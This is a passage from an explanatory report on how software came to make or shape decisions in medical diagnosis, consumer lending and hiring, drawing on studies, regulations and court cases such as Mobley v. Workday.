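Health insurance has moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona has since required an insurer's medical director to review such denials personally and use independent judgement. California's law still lets software approve treatment, so it reserves only the decisions that hurt the patient. The laws make more sense as a response to insurers' incentive to deny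 care than to worries about software's judgement, which would apply to approvals too. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews had already drawn attention to that incentive. Some states have also banned AI therapy.

### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

The best systems can now do much more than these permissions allow. In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses step by step. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it solved 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

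The hard cases were 304 diagnostic puzzles from the journal that had supplied the test cases for INTERNIST-1 in 1982. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the simulation. The doctor or AI sees two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. Another model, the Judge, scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 is enough to count as correct, on the reasoning that a diagnosis that close would leave the treatment largely unchanged.

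MAI-DxO uses a single language model to simulate five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks the tests that best distinguish them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts this with medical AI that receives all the symptoms and results at once. MAI-DxO routinely handles cases that unfold over time, which INTERNIST-1 had no good way to do.

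Choosing tests carefully also made the system cheaper. In the 2025 version, doctors spent an estimated $2,963 per case and solved 20% of the cases. OpenAI's o3 model alone solved 78.6% but spent $7,850 per case. In the five-doctor arrangement, o3 solved 79.9% at $2,397 per case, or 85.5% at $7,184 when set to prioritize accuracy. These figures combine list prices for simulated tests with $300 per visit, so they exclude the later costs of a wrong diagnosis.

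Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 physicians in the 2025 comparison had worked without textbooks or colleagues, which no sensible doctor would do on a baffling case. In the version published in *Science*, doctors without references scored 22% and those with textbooks and web searches scored 36%, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, an article for a Korean news site. The critics were right that the conditions had lowered the doctors' scores, but books and searching closed less than a quarter of the gap with the AI. The data do not address another criticism, which the same article attributes to TechCrunch, that the doctors in the study were general physicians and internists, while real hospitals send cases like these to specialists or teams.

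The simulation also leaves out much of what makes real patients difficult to diagnose, such as forgotten symptoms, understated drinking and ambiguous descriptions of pain. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result. Physicians who examined 508 of its replies flagged only eight as possible problems and decided that none gave away the diagnosis, so cheating is not a serious concern. But the invented results are designed to fit the known diagnosis, while real test results are sometimes misleading. Every case also ends in a diagnosis, whereas many people who see a doctor have nothing that needs treating, like the 49% in Leeds with unexplained pain. Performance on these hard cases is therefore a poor measure of how often the system would alarm such people for no reason.

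Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at* (2026) describes a study that *Science* published in April. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of patients whom an emergency department had already treated. Overall, the model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained their condition. Because the patients had already been treated, the study could measure the accuracy of the model's diagnoses but not their effect on patients' health. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes the same limitation for MAI-DxO, which Microsoft plans to study next with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

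### What patients already ask

Patients already use AI for health questions. Fitt Insider's *Microsoft Launches AI Health Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft examined 37.5 million conversations with its Copilot assistant and found that health was one of the main uses, and that 40% of the questions were about understanding conditions and treatments. In March 2026 the company introduced Copilot Health, which gives personal advice based on a user's medical records, wearable data and laboratory results.

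People could start using chatbots for diagnosis without any change in the law. The law restricts who may practise medicine and what a company may sell as a diagnostic device, but it has never stopped people from diagnosing themselves with whatever help they can find. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on the use its maker intends. A company that advertised a chatbot as a replacement for a diagnosis would invite regulation and lawsuits, so companies have reason to offer "information" or "support" and tell users to consult a doctor. A user who accepts the chatbot's answer and stays at home has still used it in place of a doctor's diagnosis.

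These users often need help with the part of diagnosis that language models do less well. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on research at Harvard Medical School in which models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A specialist with a full set of results needs the final diagnosis, while someone with chest pain and no tests needs the list, because it may include a condition that requires urgent treatment. But the fair comparison for that person at two in the morning may be with a search engine or a worried relative, and a current model probably does well against those.

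### The order of events

IDx-DR was authorised forty-six years after the Leeds study. The early change came in eye screening, where a machine could collect its own evidence, the answer was close to yes or no, and a company had agreed to accept liability for mistakes. If accuracy at weighing evidence had been enough, machines should have taken over the diagnosis of abdominal pain first, and much sooner.

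Capability could still be the cause if the task is defined more broadly. On this view, the Leeds computer was never good enough, because diagnosis includes examining the patient, and IDx-DR succeeded as soon as a machine could do the entire job. This explanation fits the 1970s but fits the present less well, because software that can question patients, choose tests and outscore general doctors has authority to do very little of it alone. MAI-DxO must first be tried on real patients, which is reasonable, but that trial will test its capability and won't determine who pays when it is wrong.

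Liability fits the formal changes better than capability does. In both IDx-DR and the Utah pilot, software made a decision without a doctor's approval, and its maker had insured it as one would insure a doctor. But these are only two cases, and any prudent company entering this market might buy insurance, so the policies may not have caused the change. Capability and liability are also connected, because an insurer can't set a sensible premium for software without a measured error rate. At most, the dates support the conclusion that measured accuracy made it possible for someone to accept liability, and that software was allowed to make these decisions when someone accepted it.

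Chatbots, by contrast, came to be used for diagnosis through drift. Nobody authorised them to diagnose, and their makers avoid saying that they do, but millions of people consult them anyway because they are cheap and always available. If liability keeps the formal boundary in place, MAI-DxO will remain an adviser even after a successful trial in Boston, until Microsoft, a hospital or an insurer accepts liability for its diagnoses. If capability does, hospitals should start letting it decide soon after the results come in.

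## Cost and anti-discrimination law in consumer credit

Accountability for mistakes gave people a reason to keep doctors in charge of diagnosis, but American lenders had reasons to let formulas decide. From the 1970s, a lender accused of discrimination could often defend itself more easily if a formula had made the decision, and a formula also cost less than a loan officer.

### From character to points

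In the early twentieth century, someone who wanted a loan usually had to convince a loan officer. Officers considered income and property, but also character, which they judged from an interview, a reference or the family's reputation in town. Judging character could help an applicant whose finances looked weak on paper, but it also let officers refuse women, Black applicants and strangers for reasons they never had to write down.

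In 1941 the economist David Durand used the records of several thousand instalment loans to show how lenders could give statistical weights to facts such as a borrower's time in a job. In 1956 Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded a company that later sold lenders formulas based on such weights. *An Examination of the Conceptual Issues Involved in Developing Credit Scoring Models* (1981), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, attributes lenders' interest in scoring to the rapid growth of consumer debt and to rising concern about discrimination.

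To build a scorecard, a lender compares past borrowers who repaid with those who defaulted. The method that the Chicago paper discusses, multiple discriminant analysis, finds the weights that best separate the two groups. An invented scorecard might look like this:

| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
| Home | Rents 10, owns 30 |
| Time in current job | Under 2 years 10, 2 to 8 years 25, longer 40 |
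| Bank accounts | None 0, one 15, two or more 30 |
| Earlier loans | Paid late 0, none 20, paid on time 40 |

A woman who rents, started her job a year ago, has two bank accounts and has repaid every earlier loan on time scores 90 (10 + 10 + 30 + 40). A man who owns his home, has spent nine years in his job, has one account and has never borrowed scores 105 (30 + 40 + 15 + 20).

Suppose each loan is for $1,000, and the lender earns $100 if the borrower repays and loses $900 if the borrower defaults. It breaks even when 10% of borrowers default. Its past records show the following:

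| Score | Share who default | Expected loss from defaults, per loan | Expected earnings from repayment, per loan | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 to 140 | 2% | $18 | $98 | $80 gain |
| 100 to 119 | 6% | $54 | $94 | $40 gain |
| 80 to 99 | 12% | $108 | $88 | $20 loss |
| Below 80 | 20% | $180 | $80 | $100 loss |

The lender sets its cut-off at 100, so it accepts the man and refuses the woman, although 88 of every 100 people in her band would repay. The table also shows why small loans were an obvious place to start. If a loan officer's time costs $50 per application, that cost uses up the whole expected profit on a borrower who scores 105. A clerk can add up four numbers for much less, and a computer can do it for even less.

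### Different rules for formulas and loan officers

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Regulation B contains the detailed rules under the Act.

Age was a difficult case because it helps to predict default. Congress chose a rule that depends on how the lender decides. An "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system may use age as a predictive factor, as long as the system does not count age against applicants who are 62 or older. The lender must base such a system on recent applicants who did and did not prove creditworthy, use accepted statistical methods, and retest the system periodically. A lender without such a system may generally consider age only where it bears on a specific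 aspect of creditworthiness, such as whether an applicant's income will continue after retirement until the loan is repaid.

A qualifying scorecard can give a 25-year-old fewer points than a 45-year-old. A loan officer breaks the law by refusing the 25-year-old because young people default more often, even though the scorecard relies on the same correlation.

The rule favored statistically tested systems, whether a person or a computer applied them. According to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, the definition of a sound system serves only to determine when a lender may consider age. Any other system counts as "judgmental", even if it is automated, and remains legal. A clerk using a properly tested paper scorecard could consider age, but a computer applying a banker's untested rules of thumb could not. But once a lender had a tested formula, it had little reason to pay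 someone to review its decisions.

BankersOnline's *The Regulation B Commentary Is Proposed* reports that many lenders also believed they could defend a scored decision against a charge of discrimination more easily than one based on a loan officer's judgment. Under what lawyers called the "effects test", a practice that treated everyone alike could still be illegal if it excluded one group disproportionately without a sufficient business reason. A lender with a valid scorecard could respond with data linking each attribute to default, while a lender without one had to defend the impressions of its individual loan officers. The data did not, however, prove that the scorecard was fair.

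### Correlation without explanation

Some critics thought that scoring only made prejudice look scientific. Capon (1978), in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, argued that a points system may be objective and still let a lender discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. In Capon's example, owning a home is worth 20 points more than renting. The lender does not have to show why owning a home would make someone more likely to repay, only that homeowners in its records defaulted less often.

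Capon (1982), in *Credit Scoring Systems*, called this approach "brute force empiricism" and thought it violated the traditions of American society. He wanted lenders to rely more on credit history and to be able to explain why each characteristic counted. His approach would probably have helped the woman who had repaid every loan and hurt the man who had never borrowed.

In 1979 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on similar complaints about "credit card redlining", in which card companies marked applicants down for living in certain postal districts. A postcode may predict default reasonably well, but judging applicants by it penalises them for what their neighbours did, and in segregated cities a postcode also reveals a good deal about race.

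Loan officers relied on correlations too. An officer who distrusted renters was generalising from far fewer cases than a scorecard, and probably never checked whether the generalisation held. But an officer could listen to an applicant's explanation. If the woman had changed jobs for a higher salary, an officer could have counted her year in the new job as a good sign, whereas the scorecard gave her 10 points whatever the reason for the change.

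### Reasons in place of a reviewer

The 1976 amendments required the lender to tell her why it had refused her, but did not give her a right to have anyone listen. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency now responsible for Regulation B for most lenders, gives the clearest account of this duty. The reasons must be specific, so telling her that her score was too low is not enough. The lender must name the principal factors that actually counted against her, even if their connection with repayment is unclear, but it need not explain how or why they counted.

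She lost 30 of the possible 40 points for time in her job and 20 of the possible 30 for her home, so the letter would give those two reasons. The letter meets only half of Capon's demand, since she learns which correlations the lender used but not what explains them.

The Senate committee that considered the amendments in 1976 expected the duty to discourage discrimination, teach applicants how lenders assess them, and let them correct mistakes. Applicants are often better placed to catch mistakes than even a conscientious human reviewer. Suppose the woman had really been in her job for ten years and someone had typed "1". She would see the error as soon as she read the letter, while a reviewer reading the file might see nothing wrong. Correcting it would raise her score from 90 to 120.

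The letter helps much less when an applicant's facts are correct but her circumstances are unusual. She can explain the higher salary, but the lender does not have to reconsider. Giving reasons replaced human judgement as a way to correct errors, but not as a way to make exceptions.

Complicated models make even the first part harder. With four attributes, anyone can see how each one affected the score. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of facts in ways its owner cannot follow, so lenders often use a second method to estimate which facts mattered. The CFPB's circular warned that these explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy. It said a lender that could not give specific and accurate reasons could not lawfully use the model. In May 2025 the agency withdrew the circular along with 66 other guidance documents. The National Consumer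 Law Center's note *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the withdrawal notice did not question anything the documents said. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, and it still applies.

### Automated mortgages

Lenders had scored some kinds of consumer credit for decades before scoring became common in mortgages, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003). Scoring spread to mortgages through Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two companies chartered by Congress that buy mortgages from lenders. Lenders want to be able to sell their loans, so the two companies' standards influence who gets a mortgage at thousands of banks.

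Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector, the first statistically based system for assessing mortgage applications, in 1995, and Fannie Mae soon followed with Desktop Underwriter. By 2002, lenders were using these or similar systems of their own for about two-thirds of all home mortgages (Credit Slips, *Automated Underwriting*, 2006). The programs typically approved the stronger applications and referred the doubtful ones to a human underwriter, the employee who decides whether a loan is an acceptable risk. Freddie Mac also took over from lenders some of the responsibility for the creditworthiness of borrowers whom Loan Prospector accepted.

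Automated underwriting could give an answer within minutes, and it was cheaper. In a 2002 Fannie Mae study, lenders who used it when they first met the customer reported saving about $1,300 per loan, according to Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002). Fannie Mae was promoting its own product, so the figure may be too high. Even half that saving would have been hard for a lender to ignore, because a competitor could pass it on to borrowers.

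Scoring also made the rules more flexible. Under manual underwriting, one serious flaw in an application, such as a high level of debt, was often enough to get it rejected. Under scoring, a large deposit or a long record of repayment can make up for the flaw.

In 2002, Gates, Perry and Zorn compared Loan Prospector with human underwriters to examine its effect on borrowers. They found that the program predicted default more accurately and that this accuracy led to higher approval rates, especially for groups that lenders had underserved. A lender that can better tell safe borrowers from risky ones can accept more people without more defaults.

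But Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, which had a lot to gain from the result. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants* described the study as potentially pivotal in new class actions against Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae. The finding is plausible given Meehl's comparisons of formulas with experts, but it compares a program with the underwriters of its day and does not show that the program served every group equally well.

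### Unequal scores and unequal errors

Rice and Swesnik (2014) report that lawyers who defend major banks readily admit that credit scores affect racial groups differently. Average scores can differ between groups even when the scores are accurate. If past discrimination left one group with less wealth, its members may default more often, and an accurate score will reproduce that disadvantage.

A score can also be less informative for one group than for another. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 12 will default, and the lender again breaks even at a 10% risk of default. The first group has long credit records, which let the lender identify 80 applicants with a 5% risk and 20 with a 40% risk. It accepts the 80 and refuses the 20, including 12 who would have repaid. The second group's records are too short to tell applicants apart, so the lender assigns everyone the average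 risk of 12%. It refuses all 100, including 88 who would have repaid. The forecasts are right on average for both groups, but the lender wrongly refuses far more people in the second. It never learns that they would have repaid, because it never lends to them.

In 2021 the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores in American mortgage lending predicted default less precisely for historically underserved groups, mainly because their credit files contained less information and not because the scoring models fitted them badly. They estimated that making scores equally precise would roughly halve the gap in approval rates. Returning the decision to a loan officer would not do this if the officer had only the same thin file.

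Lenders can add information from outside the usual credit file, such as rent payments and employment records. But PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that such records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. Rent payments might show that the woman in the example is reliable, but a model might also infer her race from a pattern of addresses and employers, even though it was not given her race.

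### American rules on AI lending

In April 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), takes the position that the Act does not create "disparate-impact" liability, meaning liability for a neutral practice that harms one group more than others. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the agency had never taken this position before, and that it adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most opposed.

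Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally or use a proxy to do so. But intent is easier to look for in a loan officer than in a model that never receives an applicant's race. A model can produce very unequal results that nobody intended, and the effects test was the part of Regulation B best suited to catching them. The change therefore favours automated lending, as the rule on age did fifty years earlier, although this time lenders can benefit without proving that their system is statistically sound.

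In April, the older kind of liability still applied to housing under the Fair Housing Act and under many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). Federal enforcement has weakened, though. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims in August. Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Urban League, a civil rights group, and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

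States are doing more to prevent lending discrimination as the federal government retreats. California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen fair-lending enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

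The duty to give reasons depends on enforcement. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining their use of AI. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the framework does not address models that refuse creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026)). Lenders must already give those applicants reasons, so the gap is more in supervision than in the law.

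### Whether credit was ever reserved

Statistical formulas for lending existed by 1941, and lenders could buy them by the late 1950s. Federal law gave tested formulas an advantage in 1976. Mortgage lenders adopted such formulas after 1995 and had automated most of their decisions by 2002, when Gates and colleagues published their comparison of automated and human underwriting. Freddie Mac had surely tested its program before then, but most lenders did not wait for published evidence that it was better than their staff.

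Cost best explains why lenders adopted scoring for small, numerous loans decades before they adopted it for mortgages. An officer's time could consume the profit on a small loan, while a mortgage could more easily bear the expense. Anti-discrimination law added to the incentive but did not create it, since lenders were buying formulas well before 1976. The law also covered mortgages, so it cannot explain why they changed so much later. Drift played little part, because lenders bought and installed these systems deliberately.

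No general federal law had ever required a person to make these decisions. Regulation B, as reproduced by Lexaris, describes a scoring system as one that decides whether an applicant is creditworthy "alone or in conjunction with an evaluation of additional information". Banks' own policies on which officers could approve which loans did reserve the decision for people in a weak sense, but a bank could change them whenever a program became cheaper.

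Colorado, like California, has moved towards the European approach that was applied to SCHUFA. In December 2026 its Department of Law adopted rules on automated decisions that cover lending, loan servicing and debt collection. The rules specify when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review (PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026)). Unless an exception applies, borrowers there may be able to ask for a person to hear their case, as a loan officer once did.

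## Screening and selection in hiring

Lenders knowingly gave the whole loan decision to a formula. Most employers still have a manager choose whom to hire, but software increasingly determines which applicants the manager can choose from.

In a hypothetical vacancy with 1,000 applications, software scores them all and shows the manager the top 50. The manager reads those, interviews a few people and hires one. The manager has turned down 49 applicants, and nobody has looked at the other 950. A rule that a person must make the hire would not change this process.

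The manager is also unlikely to find out what the software missed. If 20 of the 1,000 applicants were outstanding and 10 of them reached the shortlist, the manager meets 10 excellent people and has good reason to be pleased. Reading 50 of the rejected applications at random would uncover an average of only about 0.5 outstanding applicants. Repeating the check across 40 similar vacancies would uncover about 21. A manager filling one post would therefore learn almost nothing from the check, but a company that supplies the software to hundreds of employers could learn a lot.

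### Selection procedures under American civil rights law

American law regulated the screening of job applicants before employers used computers for it. Until 1965 Duke Power, an electricity company, employed Black workers at one of its North Carolina plants only in the lowest-paid department. On the day the Civil Rights Act's employment rules took effect, the company began to require two aptitude tests, in addition to a high school diploma, for new hires in the other departments. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court held that such requirements are illegal if they exclude Black applicants disproportionately and the employer cannot show that they relate to the job. Lawyers later applied the same effects test to credit decisions.

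In 1978 four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines cover anything an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision, from scored tests to casual interviews. The same rules apply whether a foreman rejects people on a hunch or a computer rejects them by formula. As a rule of thumb, the agencies treat a procedure as suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

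Suppose the 1,000 applicants are 600 men and 400 women, and the software shortlists 36 of the men (6%) and 14 of the women (3.5%). The women's rate is 58% of the men's, so the employer would have to show that the score relates to the job. If a manager then treats all 50 finalists alike, the chance of hiring a woman is 28%, although 40% of the applicants were women. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer cannot excuse a discriminatory test by pointing to a balanced final result.

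The law therefore covered the stage of hiring that software would later influence most. But it gave applicants no right to have a person read their application, and an employer with a valid test could reject any number of people without reading anything they had written.

### The admissions program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places and interviewed about a quarter of the applicants. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview, and hoped it would make the choices more consistent. He studied how the selection panel graded applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its grades had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial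 (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988).

The application form did not record race, so the school inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. The program then marked down women and ethnic minorities regardless of their academic record. The Commission for Racial Equality investigated and found the school guilty of discrimination. The school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race.

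Collier (2020), one of the two lecturers who reported the school, recalls passing an office in November 1986 where an administrator was entering applications. At Collier's request, the administrator entered one applicant as a white man. The score was 19, which meant an interview. Changing the applicant to a non-white woman raised the score to 37, which meant rejection. The administrator had raised the problem in 1984, and his manager had told him to keep it confidential. Collier had noticed handwritten numbers on the forms of people he interviewed, and had written to the dean four times to ask how the school selected them.

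Franglen designed his program to predict the panel's gradings, and it did so very well. Because the panel discriminated, greater accuracy meant copying its discrimination more closely. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias. It did make the old bias easier to prove, because anyone using it could change one fact about an applicant and see how the score changed, which is impossible with a panel's memory of a form. Despite this bias, St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster.

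The commission's remedies allowed such programs. It said that all staff involved in selection must find out what a program contains, and that no one should have sole responsibility for any stage. St George's offered places to three people it had previously turned down.

### From résumé searches to fit scores

From the late 1980s, companies sold employers software that turned paper résumés into searchable databases, and in the 1990s online job boards made it easy to apply for many more jobs. A recruiter who searches for "accountant, five years, French" and phones the first ten people on the list does not decide to reject the others, because they never appear on the screen.

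From 2006, US rules for federal contractors counted people who applied online as applicants only if, among other things, the contractor had considered them for a particular job and their résumés showed the basic qualifications. The contractor could also limit how many applications it considered by drawing a random sample. The figures used to look for discrimination therefore left out many people who thought they had applied. President Trump revoked the order behind these rules in January 2025.

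Applicant tracking systems, which began as a way to keep records of candidates, now also rank them. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers about these systems between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many employers are probably making solely automated decisions. Most of them thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and picked the candidates for the next stage.

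In one case study in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated even though a person clicked the button, so in this hiring round a human decides only about candidates the tool rated more highly.

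This closely fits the definition of drift. Managers were formally supposed to review every score, and nobody announced that they would stop. Automation bias is only part of the explanation, since a manager who never opens a low-scoring application has no chance to disagree with its score. The employers took part voluntarily, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how common the practice is. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

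ICO's *Key findings* does not count an automatic rejection as a decision when it results from a "kill question", a yes-or-no question about a matter such as the right to work in the UK, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anyone. That is sensible for a legal requirement but less convincing for a qualification the employer merely prefers, since Duke Power's diploma requirement was also a fixed rule.

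### Interviews conducted by AI

Software has also begun to conduct interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment at a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a person (13,557), an interview with an AI voice agent (40,103) or a choice between the two (13,396). The agent disclosed that it was an AI and covered the same topics as the human recruiters. In all three groups, applicants then took a standardised test, and a human recruiter reviewed the results and decided whether to make an offer.

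Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Most of the recruiters (61%) had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed after a month. This suggests that the higher offer rate was not just due to more lenient recruiters, since leniency should have led to worse matches. A later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

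Applicants did not seem to mind being interviewed by an AI. Given the choice, 78% picked the AI, and those with lower test scores were more likely to do so. Of the applicants who received a survey, 14% completed it. Among these respondents, 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of the others. However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases.

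The experiment shows that an AI can collect evidence at least as well as people do for entry-level jobs with high turnover. The AI made no decisions, but when it had done the interviewing, recruiters gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test. Software had already screened people who applied remotely. The company gave them an "engagement score" based on how much detail they supplied, and did not interview those who fell below a threshold.

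A second field experiment, *Better Together* (2025), tests the funnel more directly. It assigned 36,862 applicants for a junior software job to either ordinary résumé screening or an AI interview before human evaluation. Applicants who reached the final human interview through the AI route passed it about 20 percentage points more often than those who came through résumé screening. This is as much evidence against résumé screening as it is for AI, since a résumé reveals little about someone at the start of a career. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* suggests that machine screening could develop into machine selection, though this has already happened for applicants who never reach a recruiter.

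### Bias in language-model screening

Researchers test language models much as Collier tested Franglen's program, by changing only the name on a résumé. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ranked résumés by how closely three models matched them to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of comparisons and names associated with women in 11.1%. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five chatbot models score about 361,000 invented résumés, and found higher scores for women but lower ones for Black men. The results for women differ, probably in part because the studies used different models and methods. Newer models may behave differently, so an employer can't rely on an old test of another system.

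A small difference in scores between groups matters more when few people pass. If one group's scores are lower by a fifth of a standard deviation, and half of the advantaged group passes, about 42% of the disadvantaged group will pass. That is 84% of the advantaged group's rate, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the cut-off rises until only 5% of the advantaged group passes, as in a shortlist of 50 from 1,000, about 3.3% of the disadvantaged group will pass. The ratio falls to 65%, although the model is no more biased than before.

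Some screening errors don't fall on any particular group. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* tested two recruitment platforms in 2026 and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. An applicant who scored just below the cut-off might have scored above it on another attempt, and no manager would know. Generic CVs written by AI also scored higher than CVs written by people, even when the AI-written ones lacked obvious information.

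People who make the final hiring choice do not reliably correct a biased ranking. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose among candidates with recommendations from an AI that favoured one race. When the bias was severe, they followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that Workday was any of these (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). Mobley then alleged that employers delegated part of the selection to Workday and that its platform was the only way to apply (amended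 complaint, quoted by Epstein Becker Green).

The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed the case to continue. Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. She distinguished software that recommends some candidates and rejects others from tools such as spreadsheets, which only apply criteria an employer has set. One of Mobley's rejections had arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In her view, work that would make a human screener an agent still counts when software does it, which is close to the approach of the 1978 guidelines.

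Suing the vendor matters because one system can lead many employers to reject the same applicant. A qualified woman might apply to ten employers, each with a recruiter who has an even chance of overlooking her. If the recruiters' judgements are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand. If all ten use the same score, and it has the same even chance of being wrong about her, that chance rises to one in two. Only the vendor could see all ten rejections, and a change to its software could help her with every employer.

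Workday disputes that its software works like this. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November and reports the company's claim that it "made none of the decisions they challenge", much as SCHUFA told OQ that its clients decided. Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue, and that each employer switches them on and configures them. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled any of the features as from the 112 that had. If that is right, the software may explain only some of the rejections, and the harm may differ too much between employers for one trial. The court has not ruled on Workday's arguments.

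More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, which Lin provisionally allowed to proceed as a group claim in May 2025. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report that in June 2026 she let claims under California law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from there. In the latest ruling on the scope of the case, on 6 July, she refused Workday an immediate appeal against her decision that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A hearing on whether the plaintiffs can proceed as groups is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

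The best evidence of bias in hiring software may stay private. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman and colleagues, describes a May 2026 order in which a magistrate judge held that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and legal privilege protected it. The order gives vendors a reason to test for bias through their lawyers, since applicants then cannot see the results.

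### What hiring laws reserve

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring tools for bias every year, to publish a summary of the audit and to tell candidates about the tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if employers rely on its output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion or use it to overrule human conclusions. An employer that believes its managers give the output less weight than that can decide not to publish anything.

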